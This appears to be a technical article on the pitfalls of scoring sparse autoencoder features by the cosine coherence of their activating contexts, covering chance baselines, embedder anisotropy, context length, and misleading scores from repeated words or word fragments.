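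*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* shows that the baseline, the average cosine between images, can differ widely between models. It was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2, another model that combines images and text, and 0.07 with the image model DINOv3. The MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order. A score of 0.60 with CLIP and a score of 0.22 with DINOv3 are almost the same fraction of the way from their baselines to 1 (0.17 and 0.16). Comparing raw scores would nearly always favor CLIP over DINOv3.

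### Themes outside the embedded token

When the researcher embeds single tokens, the theme may lie in text that the embedder never receives. Wu and colleagues list the strongest tokens for two features from their first set of autoencoders:

| Theme | Ten strongest tokens | Identical pairs out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | depression (5 times), psychiatric (3 times), social (twice) | 14 |
| Caesarean sections and pregnancy | so, stat, section, c, ni, baby, sex, name, g, unit | 0 |

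The identical pairs alone contribute 14/45, or 0.31, to the depression feature's score, which is more than the later L1 autoencoder's average of 0.27 at $k = 10$. The caesarean feature has no identical pairs, and little in its token list suggests childbirth apart from "baby". But the surrounding text mentions fetal distress, an urgent caesarean section and the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's health. Removing the feature also had its largest effect on the code for a baby delivered by caesarean section in hospital.

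Both features have themes a person could name, but the second depends on context. A third feature, for wounds that fail to heal, falls in between. Its strongest tokens include "dehiscence" (the reopening of a wound), "wound" and "breakdown", but also "and", "first", "sex" and "name".

Such features may be common in this model. Wu and colleagues collected 12,891 common words that label attention had marked as relevant, and ran the test described above with codes found by removing features instead of activating them. The L1 autoencoder recovered the right code for 91% of the words, compared with 37% for the random encoder. The coding model's activation for "and" can therefore contain information about the diagnosis that an outside embedder can't get from the word alone.

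The obvious remedy is to embed a longer window. Paulo and Belrose gave their judges full contexts because many features fire on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones. However, a longer window also brings in unrelated text. To see the trade-off, suppose that an embedder simply averages one unit vector per token. In a window of $n$ tokens, $m$ tokens carry the theme and contribute the vector $t$, and the rest contribute vectors perpendicular to $t$ and to each other. The theme's share is then

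$$r = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + n - m}$$

If the theme lies in the activating token alone, $r$ is 1 for that token and 0.03 for a window of 32 tokens. If it lies in four surrounding words, $r$ is 0 for the token alone, 0.36 for a 32-token window containing those words, and 0.11 for a 128-token window containing the same four words. Real embedders let tokens influence each other before averaging, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off. A window length that suits the caesarean feature would probably lower the score of the atrial-fibrillation feature.

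Longer windows can also raise the score just because their text overlaps, as the caesarean feature shows. Its published snippets overlap, and their row numbers cover only 83 positions, so they appear to come from a single note. Longer windows would share much of their text, which would be enough to give them high cosines with each other. Taking only one window per document would prevent this overlap, but it would leave one context and no score to compute. The feature may well respond to childbirth in other notes, but these tokens don't show that it does.

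Part of this difficulty does not arise with images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* points out that a word's meaning is often unclear without a surrounding sentence, while an image can activate a feature without further context. The paper leaves adapting its score to text for future work.

### Features defined by what comes next

A language model predicts the next token, so some of its features may respond to whatever makes a particular continuation likely. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire when a number is about to follow, in contexts ending with "Turn to page", "She was born in", "The temperature reached" and "a population of". These contexts have no common subject, but a person who considered what comes next could name the theme immediately. The feature for reputation-related output, described earlier, is a real example.

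Extending the window past the activating token would include the number, but only as one token among many. It would be better to embed the continuation separately, or to compare the tokens the feature promotes, as Liu and Deng did. Their method only works for features that directly promote recognisable tokens, and few early features in Llama-3.1-8B did.

The medical coding model assigns diagnosis codes instead of predicting words, so a feature's effect on the output is judged by the codes it makes more likely, not the tokens it promotes. When Wu and colleagues set each feature to 50 on blank input, 1,353 of 6,144 SPINE features and 928 of 6,144 L1 features raised at least one code's probability by 0.5 or more. By this test, most features had no clear effect on the output that could be used in place of a low coherence score.

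### One concept in several languages or spellings

A feature can respond to a single concept in many languages, as the December feature described earlier probably does. Its score would depend on whether the outside embedder gives similar vectors to translations.

Suppose a feature for dogs has ten top contexts, two in each of five languages. Suppose also that an embedder trained mainly on English gives a cosine of 0.6 to pairs of contexts in the same language and 0.05 to pairs in different languages. Only 5 of the 45 pairs share a language, so the score is (5 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.05)/45, or 0.11. A multilingual embedder that gave 0.6 to every pair would raise the score to 0.60.

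Different spellings of a term lower the score less when the embedder represents them similarly. In the list that Wu and colleagues give for their atrial-fibrillation feature, the full term appears 12 times, "afib" 7 times and "a fib" once. The two terms are identical in 87 of the 190 pairs, or 46%. For the score to be close to 1, as they report, the embedder must also place the abbreviations close to the full term. An embedder is less likely to do this for rare misspellings or abbreviations used at only one hospital.

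### Comparing contexts by the features they share

The measure described earlier, which compares inputs by the dictionary features they share, avoids the need for a better embedder by not using one. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* calls it the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects using the properties they share and those that only one of them has.

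A feature counts as active on an input if its activation there exceeds its average over the training data. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two inputs, their similarity is

$$T(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}$$

Here $|A \cap B|$ is the number of shared features, and the other two terms count the features active on only one of the inputs. The paper sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which gives the default version described earlier. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of inputs that activate it. Repeating the calculation on one dictionary with different pairs changed the average by only about 0.00001.

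This score could help with grammar and format if the dictionary has several features for such properties. Suppose two pieces of code both contain a return statement, but one is from a game and the other from a payroll program. Each activates 32 features, and they share 12, for indentation, brackets, variable names and so on. Their similarity is 12/(12 + 20 + 20), or 0.23, even if a topic-based embedder gives them a low similarity. The score might also help when the theme is in the surrounding text, because the model activation for a token contains information from its context. When the caesarean feature is active on the token "so", other features related to childbirth may be active too.

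A feature with a broad theme, such as togetherness, could still score low, because a wedding speech and an account of a flood would activate mostly different features. If two inputs share only the feature being scored and each activates 32 features, their similarity is 1/(1 + 31 + 31), or 0.016. This minimum falls as more features are active, from 0.053 when each input activates 10 features to 0.008 when each activates 64. That may partly explain why the paper's highest scores came from TopK dictionaries with only 10 active features per input.

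The paper tested the Tversky score only on images. It compared the score with the MonoSemanticity score on features from 54 autoencoders, 18 for each of three models, using each model as the embedder for its own features. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Agreement was weakest with CLIP, the embedder with the highest baseline. For two DINOv3 features, the Tversky score fits the paper's example images better. One feature fires on islands and musical instruments, and the other on animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score is about 0.3 for both and slightly higher for the second, while the Tversky score is 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

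The paper also tested whether the Tversky score predicts the effect of removing features. It trained classifiers to recognise 100 image categories from the feature activations, then removed the features that mattered most for a category. Across CLIP dictionaries, the drop in accuracy after removing four features correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89 respectively. But sparser dictionaries tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops when only a few features were removed, so sparsity may account for part of the correlation. None of these tests compared the Tversky score with human judgement of individual features.

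Because the score relies on features that occur together, it would probably be low for a feature with a clear theme that appears in many unrelated settings. For text, a researcher would also have to choose between using the features active on one token and those active on a whole window.

### The bias towards single words

When a researcher embeds single tokens, a feature that fires on only one token scores exactly 1, whatever the token is. Features that fire on varied texts with a shared theme tend to rank far below it.

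The AI company Anthropic published a rubric in 2024 that treats variety differently. Its researchers used it to rate the complexity of features:

| Mark | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Diverse contexts with an interesting common theme | Feelings of togetherness |
| 4 | A high-level structure of meaning | Return statements in code |
| 3 | A phrase, a category or a sentence structure | Website URLs |
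| 2 | One word, in several languages or spellings | Mentions of "dog" |
| 1 | One token | An opening bracket |

A separate scale measures consistency, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). The Anthropic researchers used both scales to rate 100 features without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. A feature for togetherness can get the highest score for both consistency and complexity, but its coherence score would probably be low, because that score combines consistency with how similar the contexts are in every other respect.

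A feature whose contexts all fit a broad theme can score the same as one with exceptions in half of its contexts, as two constructed examples show. The first feature has ten contexts that all share the theme with $r = 0.22$, so its score is 0.22. The second fires on the same word in five of its ten contexts and on five unrelated words in the rest. If the unrelated words have a cosine of 0 with everything else, only the ten pairs of identical words, out of 45 pairs in total, add to the score, which is 10/45, again 0.22.

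Other measures can have a similar bias. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared features in Pythia and Mamba, two small language models with different designs. They matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own on the same text. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 were mostly single-token features, while many complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They suggest that two complex features may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it.

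Wang and colleagues checked this pattern with Anthropic's rubric, using the language model GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o rated each feature from ten 17-token passages and their activations. Simpler features tended to have higher correlations. So few features got a 5 that the comparison left that group out. The bias can still do harm even though such features are rare, because someone looking for abstract concepts may be looking for them.

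To control for complexity, Wang and colleagues compared each feature's correlation between Pythia and Mamba with its correlation between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. The averages were 0.74 and 0.76 respectively, so most of the shortfall from 1 was not due to the difference in architecture. A similar correction for coherence would rank features only against others with the same complexity score. Scoring complexity requires a language model call for each feature, although the passages are short. But the same model could also rate consistency from those passages, which would remove much of the reason for computing a cosine.

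Complexity may also distort comparisons between layers. Wang and colleagues found that correlations fell towards the later layers of Pythia, and inferred that features become more complex with depth. If so, average coherence could fall from one layer to the next even if the features were just as easy to understand.

A score with this bias can still agree well with people's judgments when they are asked about similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a study that collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from a group of 71 people. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority chose the feature with the higher MonoSemanticity score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1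 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This question favours a feature for close-up photographs of koalas over one for togetherness, even if people could name both themes. The result supports the score as a measure of visual similarity, but it doesn't show how often people understand a feature whose images look different.

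## What a score near zero can mean

A coherence score near zero shows that the outside embedder places a feature's contexts far apart, but they may still have something in common. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading, gives the usual reading of a single cosine, that two texts with a value close to 0 differ in meaning. Such texts can still share a theme, as the hypothetical passive-voice feature illustrated.

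*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives a toy example in which hand-made vectors for "cancer therapy" and "weather forecast" have a cosine of 0. Both phrases put one noun in front of another, so a feature for compound nouns would fire on both. The tutorial's general advice is to decide what should count as similar before computing any angle. Someone who uses a ready-made embedder leaves that decision to the people who trained it.

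### Two features with low scores

Wu and colleagues show two features of their SPINE autoencoder as examples of low cosine similarity. They consider feature 264, described earlier, interpretable, with tokens that range from food to pneumothorax. They find no theme in the tokens that feature 129 fires on, and title it with three question marks. They give no figure for either score, describing the first only as closer to 0 and the second as very small.

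They expected a low score for feature 129, but they told it apart from feature 264 by other means, mainly by reading the tokens. A researcher who discarded all low-scoring features would lose both.

Some features have no score. Wu and colleagues note that their dictionaries contain dead features, which never fire, and a feature with a single context has no pairs to compare. If a program gives these features a score of 0, they are counted among the near-zero ones and make the dictionary look less coherent than it is. It is safer to record their scores as missing.

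### Near zero compared with what

The simplest reference point is a set of vectors that point in random directions. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of two such vectors has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/d$. The cosines of different pairs are uncorrelated, even if the pairs have a vector in common, so the variance of the average is $1/d$ divided by the number of pairs. The standard deviation of the score is therefore

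$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k(k-1)\,d}}$$

The embedder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 384 dimensions. With $k = 10$, the standard deviation is about 0.008, so a score of 0.05 is more than six standard deviations above zero. By this measure, even a score that small would be strong evidence that the contexts share something.

This standard is too lenient, because real embeddings do not point in random directions. They lean towards a common direction, which gives unrelated texts a positive cosine, and they vary much more along some directions than others. Both are forms of anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured them for nineteen models on seven collections of short texts. The last column is the participation ratio, which estimates the share of its dimensions that a model effectively uses:

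| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of dimensions in effective use |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 37% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 22% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 15% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 12% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.3% |

The first four are sentence embedders. BERT and GPT-2 are language models that nobody has trained to compare texts.

all-MiniLM-L6 has 384 dimensions, and 37% of that is about 142. Putting 142 into the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0125, and the chance level is 0.018 instead of 0. A score of 0.05 is then only about 2.6 standard deviations above chance. If a dictionary had 100,000 features that fired on random texts, roughly 500 of them would score at least that high.

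The chance level also depends on the collection of text. Liu and Shu (2026) report in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit have an average cosine of 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, about seven times Parupudi's figure for the same model. A score of 0.05 would therefore be above chance on Parupudi's texts but below chance on the Reddit comments.

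On hospital notes, a score of zero may be far below what meaningless features get. Wu and colleagues' random encoder scored between 0.24 and 0.26, so a feature near zero has more varied tokens than a typical random direction. That doesn't necessarily mean it lacks a theme, because repeated tokens raise the average and a feature with ten different tokens has no repeats.

*ReGround* (2026) gives a rough idea of how high related texts score. It used all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare reviewers' comments on scientific papers with the passages or captions the comments were about, and the average cosine was 0.377. With this embedder, two clearly connected texts can therefore have a cosine well below 1.

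Removing the common direction changes what a cosine of zero means. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) embedded research papers on transportation and found a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs. Subtracting the mean embedding, removing the direction of greatest variation and rescaling each dimension lowered the median to −0.010, although any two papers still had transportation in common. On the corrected scale, zero means that two papers are about as similar as a typical pair in the collection.

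### The length of the contexts

Text length can move a feature's score towards or away from the chance level. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then to longer extracts of up to 150 words, and computed the average cosine at each length. With BGE-base, the average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With BGE, a feature that fires mostly on headlines could therefore score below the average for random text just because headlines are short.

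The effect was large enough to undermine a published result. Liu had earlier reported that conservative users' comments became more alike after December 2022, relative to their previous trend, while left-leaning users' comments changed much less. Liu measured similarity as the average cosine between DeBERTa embeddings. To test whether length could explain the result, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any other connection with the author's politics or the date. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

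The same replacement gives a distribution of chance scores for a single feature. You swap each of its ten contexts for a random one of similar length from the same collection, score the ten substitutes, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 400 of the 1,000 sets score at least as high as the feature, its contexts are no closer together than random text. If only two sets do, the feature's contexts share something that the embedder detects, though it may be trivial, such as being in the same language. This method needs no assumptions about dimensions or bell curves.

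Texts still need to be matched for length after the mean embedding is subtracted. When Liu and Shu subtracted the mean of the whole collection from the DeBERTa embeddings and rescaled the results to length one, the average cosine was 0.337 for 10-word extracts, 0.026 for 40-word extracts and 0.321 for 150-word extracts of the same comments. A researcher who used only the 40-word extracts might conclude from the score near zero that the comments were unrelated. The rescaling can also reverse a genuine effect, as it did in a reanalysis of a well-known experiment on AI-assisted writing.

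### Whether the cosine measures meaning at all

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection, that the cosine between learned vectors can be arbitrary. They analyse linear models of the kind used in recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two vectors.

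Suppose two items have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all inner products stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two items are now $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine is −0.8. One of the two training objectives that Steck and colleagues study has the same value for all of these scalings. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, however closely related they are.

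The other objective penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, which determines their scaling. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines measure similarity well. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their proofs and simulations cover only linear models.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues in response that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. It claims that keeping every vector at length one during training rules out rescalings like the one above, because they would change the lengths. The proof overlooks a special case. The vectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ keep length one if their coordinates are multiplied by $a$ and $b$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 2$, but their cosine becomes $(a^2 - b^2)/2$, which can take any value between −1 and 1. No such rescaling keeps every vector in a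 large and varied set at length one, so the paper's conclusion should still hold for a text embedder.

According to Bouhsine, sentence-transformers models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 normalise their vectors during training. He concedes that Steck and colleagues' objection applies to models trained on plain inner products, and that normalising those models' vectors afterwards does not fix the problem. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also recommend training on cosine similarity itself.

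When the coherence score uses an ordinary sentence embedder, its cosines aren't arbitrary, because the embedder was trained with the cosine. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparing contexts by the raw activations of a language model. Training with the cosine also doesn't give zero a fixed meaning, since E5-large was trained that way and still gives random pairs an average cosine of 0.696.

Parupudi tested how well the cosine tracks meaning by comparing it with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. On one standard benchmark, the average Spearman correlation was 0.86 for models whose variance is spread over many directions, which include all the sentence embedders in the table, and 0.48 for models whose variance is concentrated in a few. The best of eighteen other simple measures improved on the cosine by only 0.001 on average for the first group, so another formula is unlikely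 to help a feature that scores near zero with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For the second group, measures based on the rank order of the coordinates or on absolute differences improved on the cosine by about 0.05.

Correcting the embeddings also helps only some models. Removing the ten leading directions raised the concentrated models' average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42 and lowered the others' by 0.014. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening, which makes the variance equal in all directions, hurt every model tested. With a standard sentence embedder, it is better to leave the vectors unchanged and compare the score with a chance distribution.

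Human similarity ratings concern whole sentences, so even a high correlation with them doesn't show that an embedder captures a particular theme. For single words, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgement, even when the two vectors come from the same word in different contexts. If a researcher uses BERT to embed each activating token in its context, features that fire on common words may score lower for this reason alone.

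### Checking one feature

A series of checks can distinguish features like 264 from features like 129. An invented feature that fires when a text reports that something came too late will illustrate them. In its contexts, an ambulance arrives after the patient has died, a software company fixes a flaw a week after a break-in, farmers light fires when frost has already killed the blossom, and a student applies the day after the deadline. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and windows of 32 tokens, the top ten contexts score 0.04, while random windows average 0.02. All the figures for this feature are also invented, but they are consistent with the formulas.

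A score near zero is informative only if the feature fires often enough to be judged, so this should be checked first. With three contexts, the standard deviation of a chance score is about 0.05, so a score of 0.04 or 0.10 would be weak evidence either way. The lateness feature fires on one window in a thousand, which gives plenty of contexts from different documents. A rarer feature can be judged by running the model on more text, and if that isn't possible, there is too little evidence to judge it.

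Next, someone reads about twenty contexts, one per document, with the activating tokens marked. The marks are needed here because the contexts are mostly about medicine, software and farming, while the marked tokens are words such as "after", "already" and "late". Any theme the reader sees is still only a hypothesis, since people can find patterns in unrelated texts. To check how often that happens, the reader also gets several lists of random contexts, without being told which lists are random. If the reader sees no theme, there may still be one that is too subtle to notice in twenty examples.

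Averaging can detect such a theme, as the shared-direction model explained. Take a larger number of contexts, split them at random into two halves with no document in both, and subtract the average embedding of random windows from each. Then average each half and compute the cosine between the two averages. If the theme makes up a share $r$ of each embedding's squared length and each half has $n$ contexts, the expected cosine is about the square of the cosine between one average and the theme, given earlier:

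$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

| Theme's share $r$ | 5 contexts in each half | 50 in each half | 500 in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

If two halves have nothing in common, their cosine varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. With five contexts in each half, the lateness feature's expected cosine is 0.09, which is indistinguishable from chance. But with fifty in each half, a cosine of 0.51 is conclusive evidence that the contexts have something in common, even though their coherence score is 0.04.

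If the cosine stays near 0 as the halves grow, the contexts may have no theme that the embedder captures. But a larger sample also includes weaker activations, which would dilute a theme that appears only in the strongest ones. Collecting strong activations from more text avoids this problem.

The average vector can also help identify the theme. A researcher can rank a fresh set of random windows by their cosine with it, then check what the closest ones are about and whether the feature fires on them. The lateness feature fires on five of the closest 100 windows, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

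Breaking the cosine into parts is another way to find a small theme. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis to express embeddings along axes that people can often interpret. The cosine between two texts is then the sum of the products of their values on each axis. If every context has a value of 0.22 on an axis for lateness, that axis adds about 0.05 to every pair's cosine, but negative terms from other axes can bring the total back to 0. A researcher would look for an axis on which nearly all the contexts have unusually high values. The paper also gives a statistical method for deciding which axes matter. If no axis stands out, the theme may still be spread over several.

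A feature with several unrelated themes can also have a stable average. Suppose a feature has 100 contexts in ten unrelated groups of ten, with a cosine of 0.5 within groups and 0 between them. Only 450 of the 4,950 pairs are within a group, so the score is 0.045. A random split puts members of most groups in both halves, so the two averages would still be similar. Clustering the contexts would reveal the groups. But clustering algorithms return groups for any data, so the researcher should run the same algorithm on random contexts and check that the feature's groups are tighter than the random ones.

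The lateness feature's contexts also cluster by subject, such as medicine, software and farming, but a reader finds the same relation between events in every cluster. In a polysemantic feature, the contexts in each cluster would activate the feature for a different reason.

Varying the context length and the embedder shows how much the low score depends on them. When the researcher embeds only the sentence with the activating token, the lateness feature scores 0.07, against 0.02 for random sentences, because less of each embedding is about the surrounding story. With bge-small-en-v1.5 and the original windows, the feature scores 0.49, against 0.47 for random windows. Relative to chance, 0.49 is no better than the original 0.04. If a feature scores at chance in every version, the finding applies only to the embedders and lengths tested.

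The next step is an intruder test with many trials on the same feature, since a single correct answer can be luck. For one L1 feature from Wu and colleagues, only one of the two experts found the foreign context, and the experts explained that when they see no theme, they choose essentially at random. A judge who guesses on 20 trials gets four right on average, and nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

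The foreign contexts should cover the same subjects as the activating ones, or judges may identify them by subject instead of by event. In the constructed case, each foreign context describes a medical emergency, software release or harvest in which nothing was late. The judge identifies the foreign context in 13 of 20 trials. After correcting for guessing, this corresponds to real recognition in about 56% of trials.

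The last check is whether the feature responds to the proposed theme, since the marked tokens could also mean that it responds to "after" and similar words in any context. The researcher writes or collects 100 sentences about something that came too late and 100 neutral ones with the same words, such as "After lunch they walked to the beach." The feature fires on 61 of the first set and 3 of the second. The researcher concludes that the feature has a theme people can name, and that its score was low only because the subjects varied. If it had fired equally on both sets, the researcher would have concluded that it responds to a few common words.

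### When every check fails

Suppose instead that the averages of the two halves were unrelated, the clusters were no tighter than those of random contexts, changing the length or embedder didn't help, and the judges found 5 of 20. The feature may be noise, an accident of training that slightly improves the reconstruction but represents nothing. Or it may have a theme that neither the embedders nor the judges can recognise. Crowdworkers would probably find no pattern in a feature for a particular family of chemical names, and some of the regularities that help a model predict text may have no name.

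These explanations are hard to separate, for example in satellite data. Benson and colleagues compared their features with existing maps of land cover and other properties, which they sorted into 20 groups of concepts. They counted a feature as aligned with a group if its activation distinguished at least one class in the group with an accuracy of 0.65 or more, where 0.5 is chance. Among the AlphaEarth features that reached at least 0.51 for some class, 88% aligned with at most one group, and most aligned with none.

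A feature that matches no group might represent something real that the maps omit, such as an unusual crop rotation, or it might be noise. The lack of a match can't distinguish the two, because the list of concepts is finite and features from the autoencoder with a frozen random decoder also aligned with few groups.

Two kinds of further evidence can suggest that a feature with a score near zero still has a real theme. If a second autoencoder, trained from a different random seed, has a feature that fires on nearly the same tokens, the first feature is less likely to be an accident of one training run, although its theme still has no name. The feature's effect on the model's output can also be evidence, if it clearly differs from the effect of random directions.

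If these checks leave the question open, the accurate record is "no theme found", together with the number of contexts, the embedders and the judges, because the checks cannot establish that the feature is uninterpretable.

A large dictionary has too many low-scoring features to run all these checks on each one, but a researcher can check a random sample to estimate how often a low score is misleading. If 12 of 40 near-zero features turn out to have a theme, the estimated share is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. Discarding every near-zero feature in that dictionary would remove many that people can understand. The estimate is probably too low, because the checks may have missed themes in some of the other 28.

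## Why a middling or high score can mislead

Suppose a feature's top ten contexts score 0.36. With all-mpnet-base-v2, unrelated texts usually score around 0.1 or less, so at least some of the contexts have something in common. The score doesn't show whether all ten share it, whether it is more than a repeated word, or whether it affects the model's computation.

### Two themes behind one average

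A feature might have five top contexts about tax law and five about goldfish. If contexts on the same subject have a cosine of 0.8 and all other pairs have a cosine of 0, then 20 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 0.8, and the score is 16/45, or about 0.36. Ten contexts that all have a cosine of 0.36 with each other get the same score, but the median cosine is 0.36 for those contexts and 0 for the feature with two subjects.

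In this example, we can work out the group sizes from the individual cosines. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If contexts A and C are each 37 degrees from B, they are at most 74 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.28. Contexts whose cosines are all either 0.8 or 0 must therefore fall into separate groups, and 20 pairs at 0.8 among ten contexts can only come from two groups of five. Real cosines are less tidy, and the argument fails for values below about 0.71, because A and C can be at right angles when each is more than 45 degrees from B. Printing the full table of cosines with similar contexts next to each other then helps, because groups show up as blocks.

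Unequal groups can produce a much higher score:

| Contexts in each group | Pairs within a group | Score | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 21 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 24 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| 8 and 2 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 9 and 1 | 36 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The median doesn't reveal the problem in the last three rows. Each context's average similarity to the other nine is more useful there. In the last row, that average is 0 for the odd context and 0.71 for each of the others.

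Two groups of contexts can share one theme. The contexts of the lateness feature also clustered by subject, although a reader found the same relation between events in every cluster. Cosines can help identify the groups, but someone still has to read them and decide whether one description fits both.

### Repeated words and passages

A feature can fire on sentences about different subjects because they share a single word. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines publicly available dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, with a label for each feature written by a language model. One label reads "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature fires on the word "exposure" in sentences about loud noise and new ideas, as its label suggests, but also in a sentence about camera settings.

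Ronge and colleagues didn't measure cosines, but the likely scores are easy to work out. If a researcher embeds only the activating tokens, ten copies of "exposure" score exactly 1. If the researcher embeds whole windows, the score is middling because passages about hearing damage and photography lie far apart. A researcher couldn't tell from either score that the feature follows a simple rule and responds to one word.

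Comparing the feature's windows with random windows that contain "exposure", whether or not the feature fires on them, can show how much of the similarity comes from the word itself. If the random windows score 0.21 and the feature's windows score 0.22, the word accounts for almost all of their similarity. If the feature's windows score 0.45 instead, the feature probably selects one sense of the word or one kind of text.

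A feature can also fire on only part of a word. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that fires on the fragment "coff", and so also on "coffin". Another, whose label mentions Morocco, fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A list of top contexts can easily hide this. If 19 of every 20 uses of "coff" in a collection come from "coffee", ten contexts drawn at random will all mention coffee about 60% of the time. Those contexts would have a high similarity score, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the feature represents coffee.

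Ronge and colleagues also tested how the "coff" feature affects the output. They gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which the unmodified model continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model expressed the same idea with other words, such as "casket", as one would expect if the feature represents a string of letters.

They conclude that such features undermine the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. A more limited conclusion is that the labels are wrong. Anyone who knows the "coff" rule can predict when the feature fires, so the feature is interpretable in that sense, though it is of little use to someone looking for the concept of coffee.

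In another case, the feature depends on the words just before the activating token. Its label is "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", and not on "coffee" alone. In ordinary text, a drink usually follows "cup of" or "drank", so the contexts would look coherent and suggest that the feature responds to drinks.

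Coherent contexts also don't show how one feature differs from another. Ronge and colleagues found five features in a single layer with labels related to coffee, and wrote ten terms to fit each label. The intended feature was the most active one on only two of the five lists. All five features could have high coherence scores, and a researcher couldn't tell from the scores or the labels which one to use.

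Whole passages can recur too. Ten copies of a software licence that differ only in the year and the owner's name would score close to 1, and a program that removes only exact duplicates wouldn't remove them. Since the copies are nearly identical, they can't show which part of the passage activates the feature. It might respond to licences in general, to the word "warranty" or to a run of capital letters. A researcher can find out by changing one part of the passage at a time and running the model again.

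A language model can check a whole dictionary for surface rules of this kind. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model judge ten strongly activating contexts for each feature, each from a different document. A feature passed if at least six contexts shared a meaning or function and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, boilerplate, punctuation and local grammar.

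They sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary for the language model Qwen3.5-9B. In an ordinary dictionary, which encodes one token at a time, 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% in a dictionary that encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, but a single model judged which features passed.

The 83% of ordinary features that failed aren't all trivial, because the figure includes features for which the judge found no common rule. Some failures would also be easy to name, since a feature for one politician or for the passive voice counts as following a surface rule under this rubric. The test therefore measures how common abstract features are, not how many features have high coherence scores because of repeated strings.

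Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested whether features detect a theme or only the words that usually accompany it. They chose the feature in each dictionary that best detected backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. A language model then rewrote the test passages to keep the change of plan but remove cues such as "wait". The feature from the passage-level dictionary still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from two token-level dictionaries detected less than 5%.

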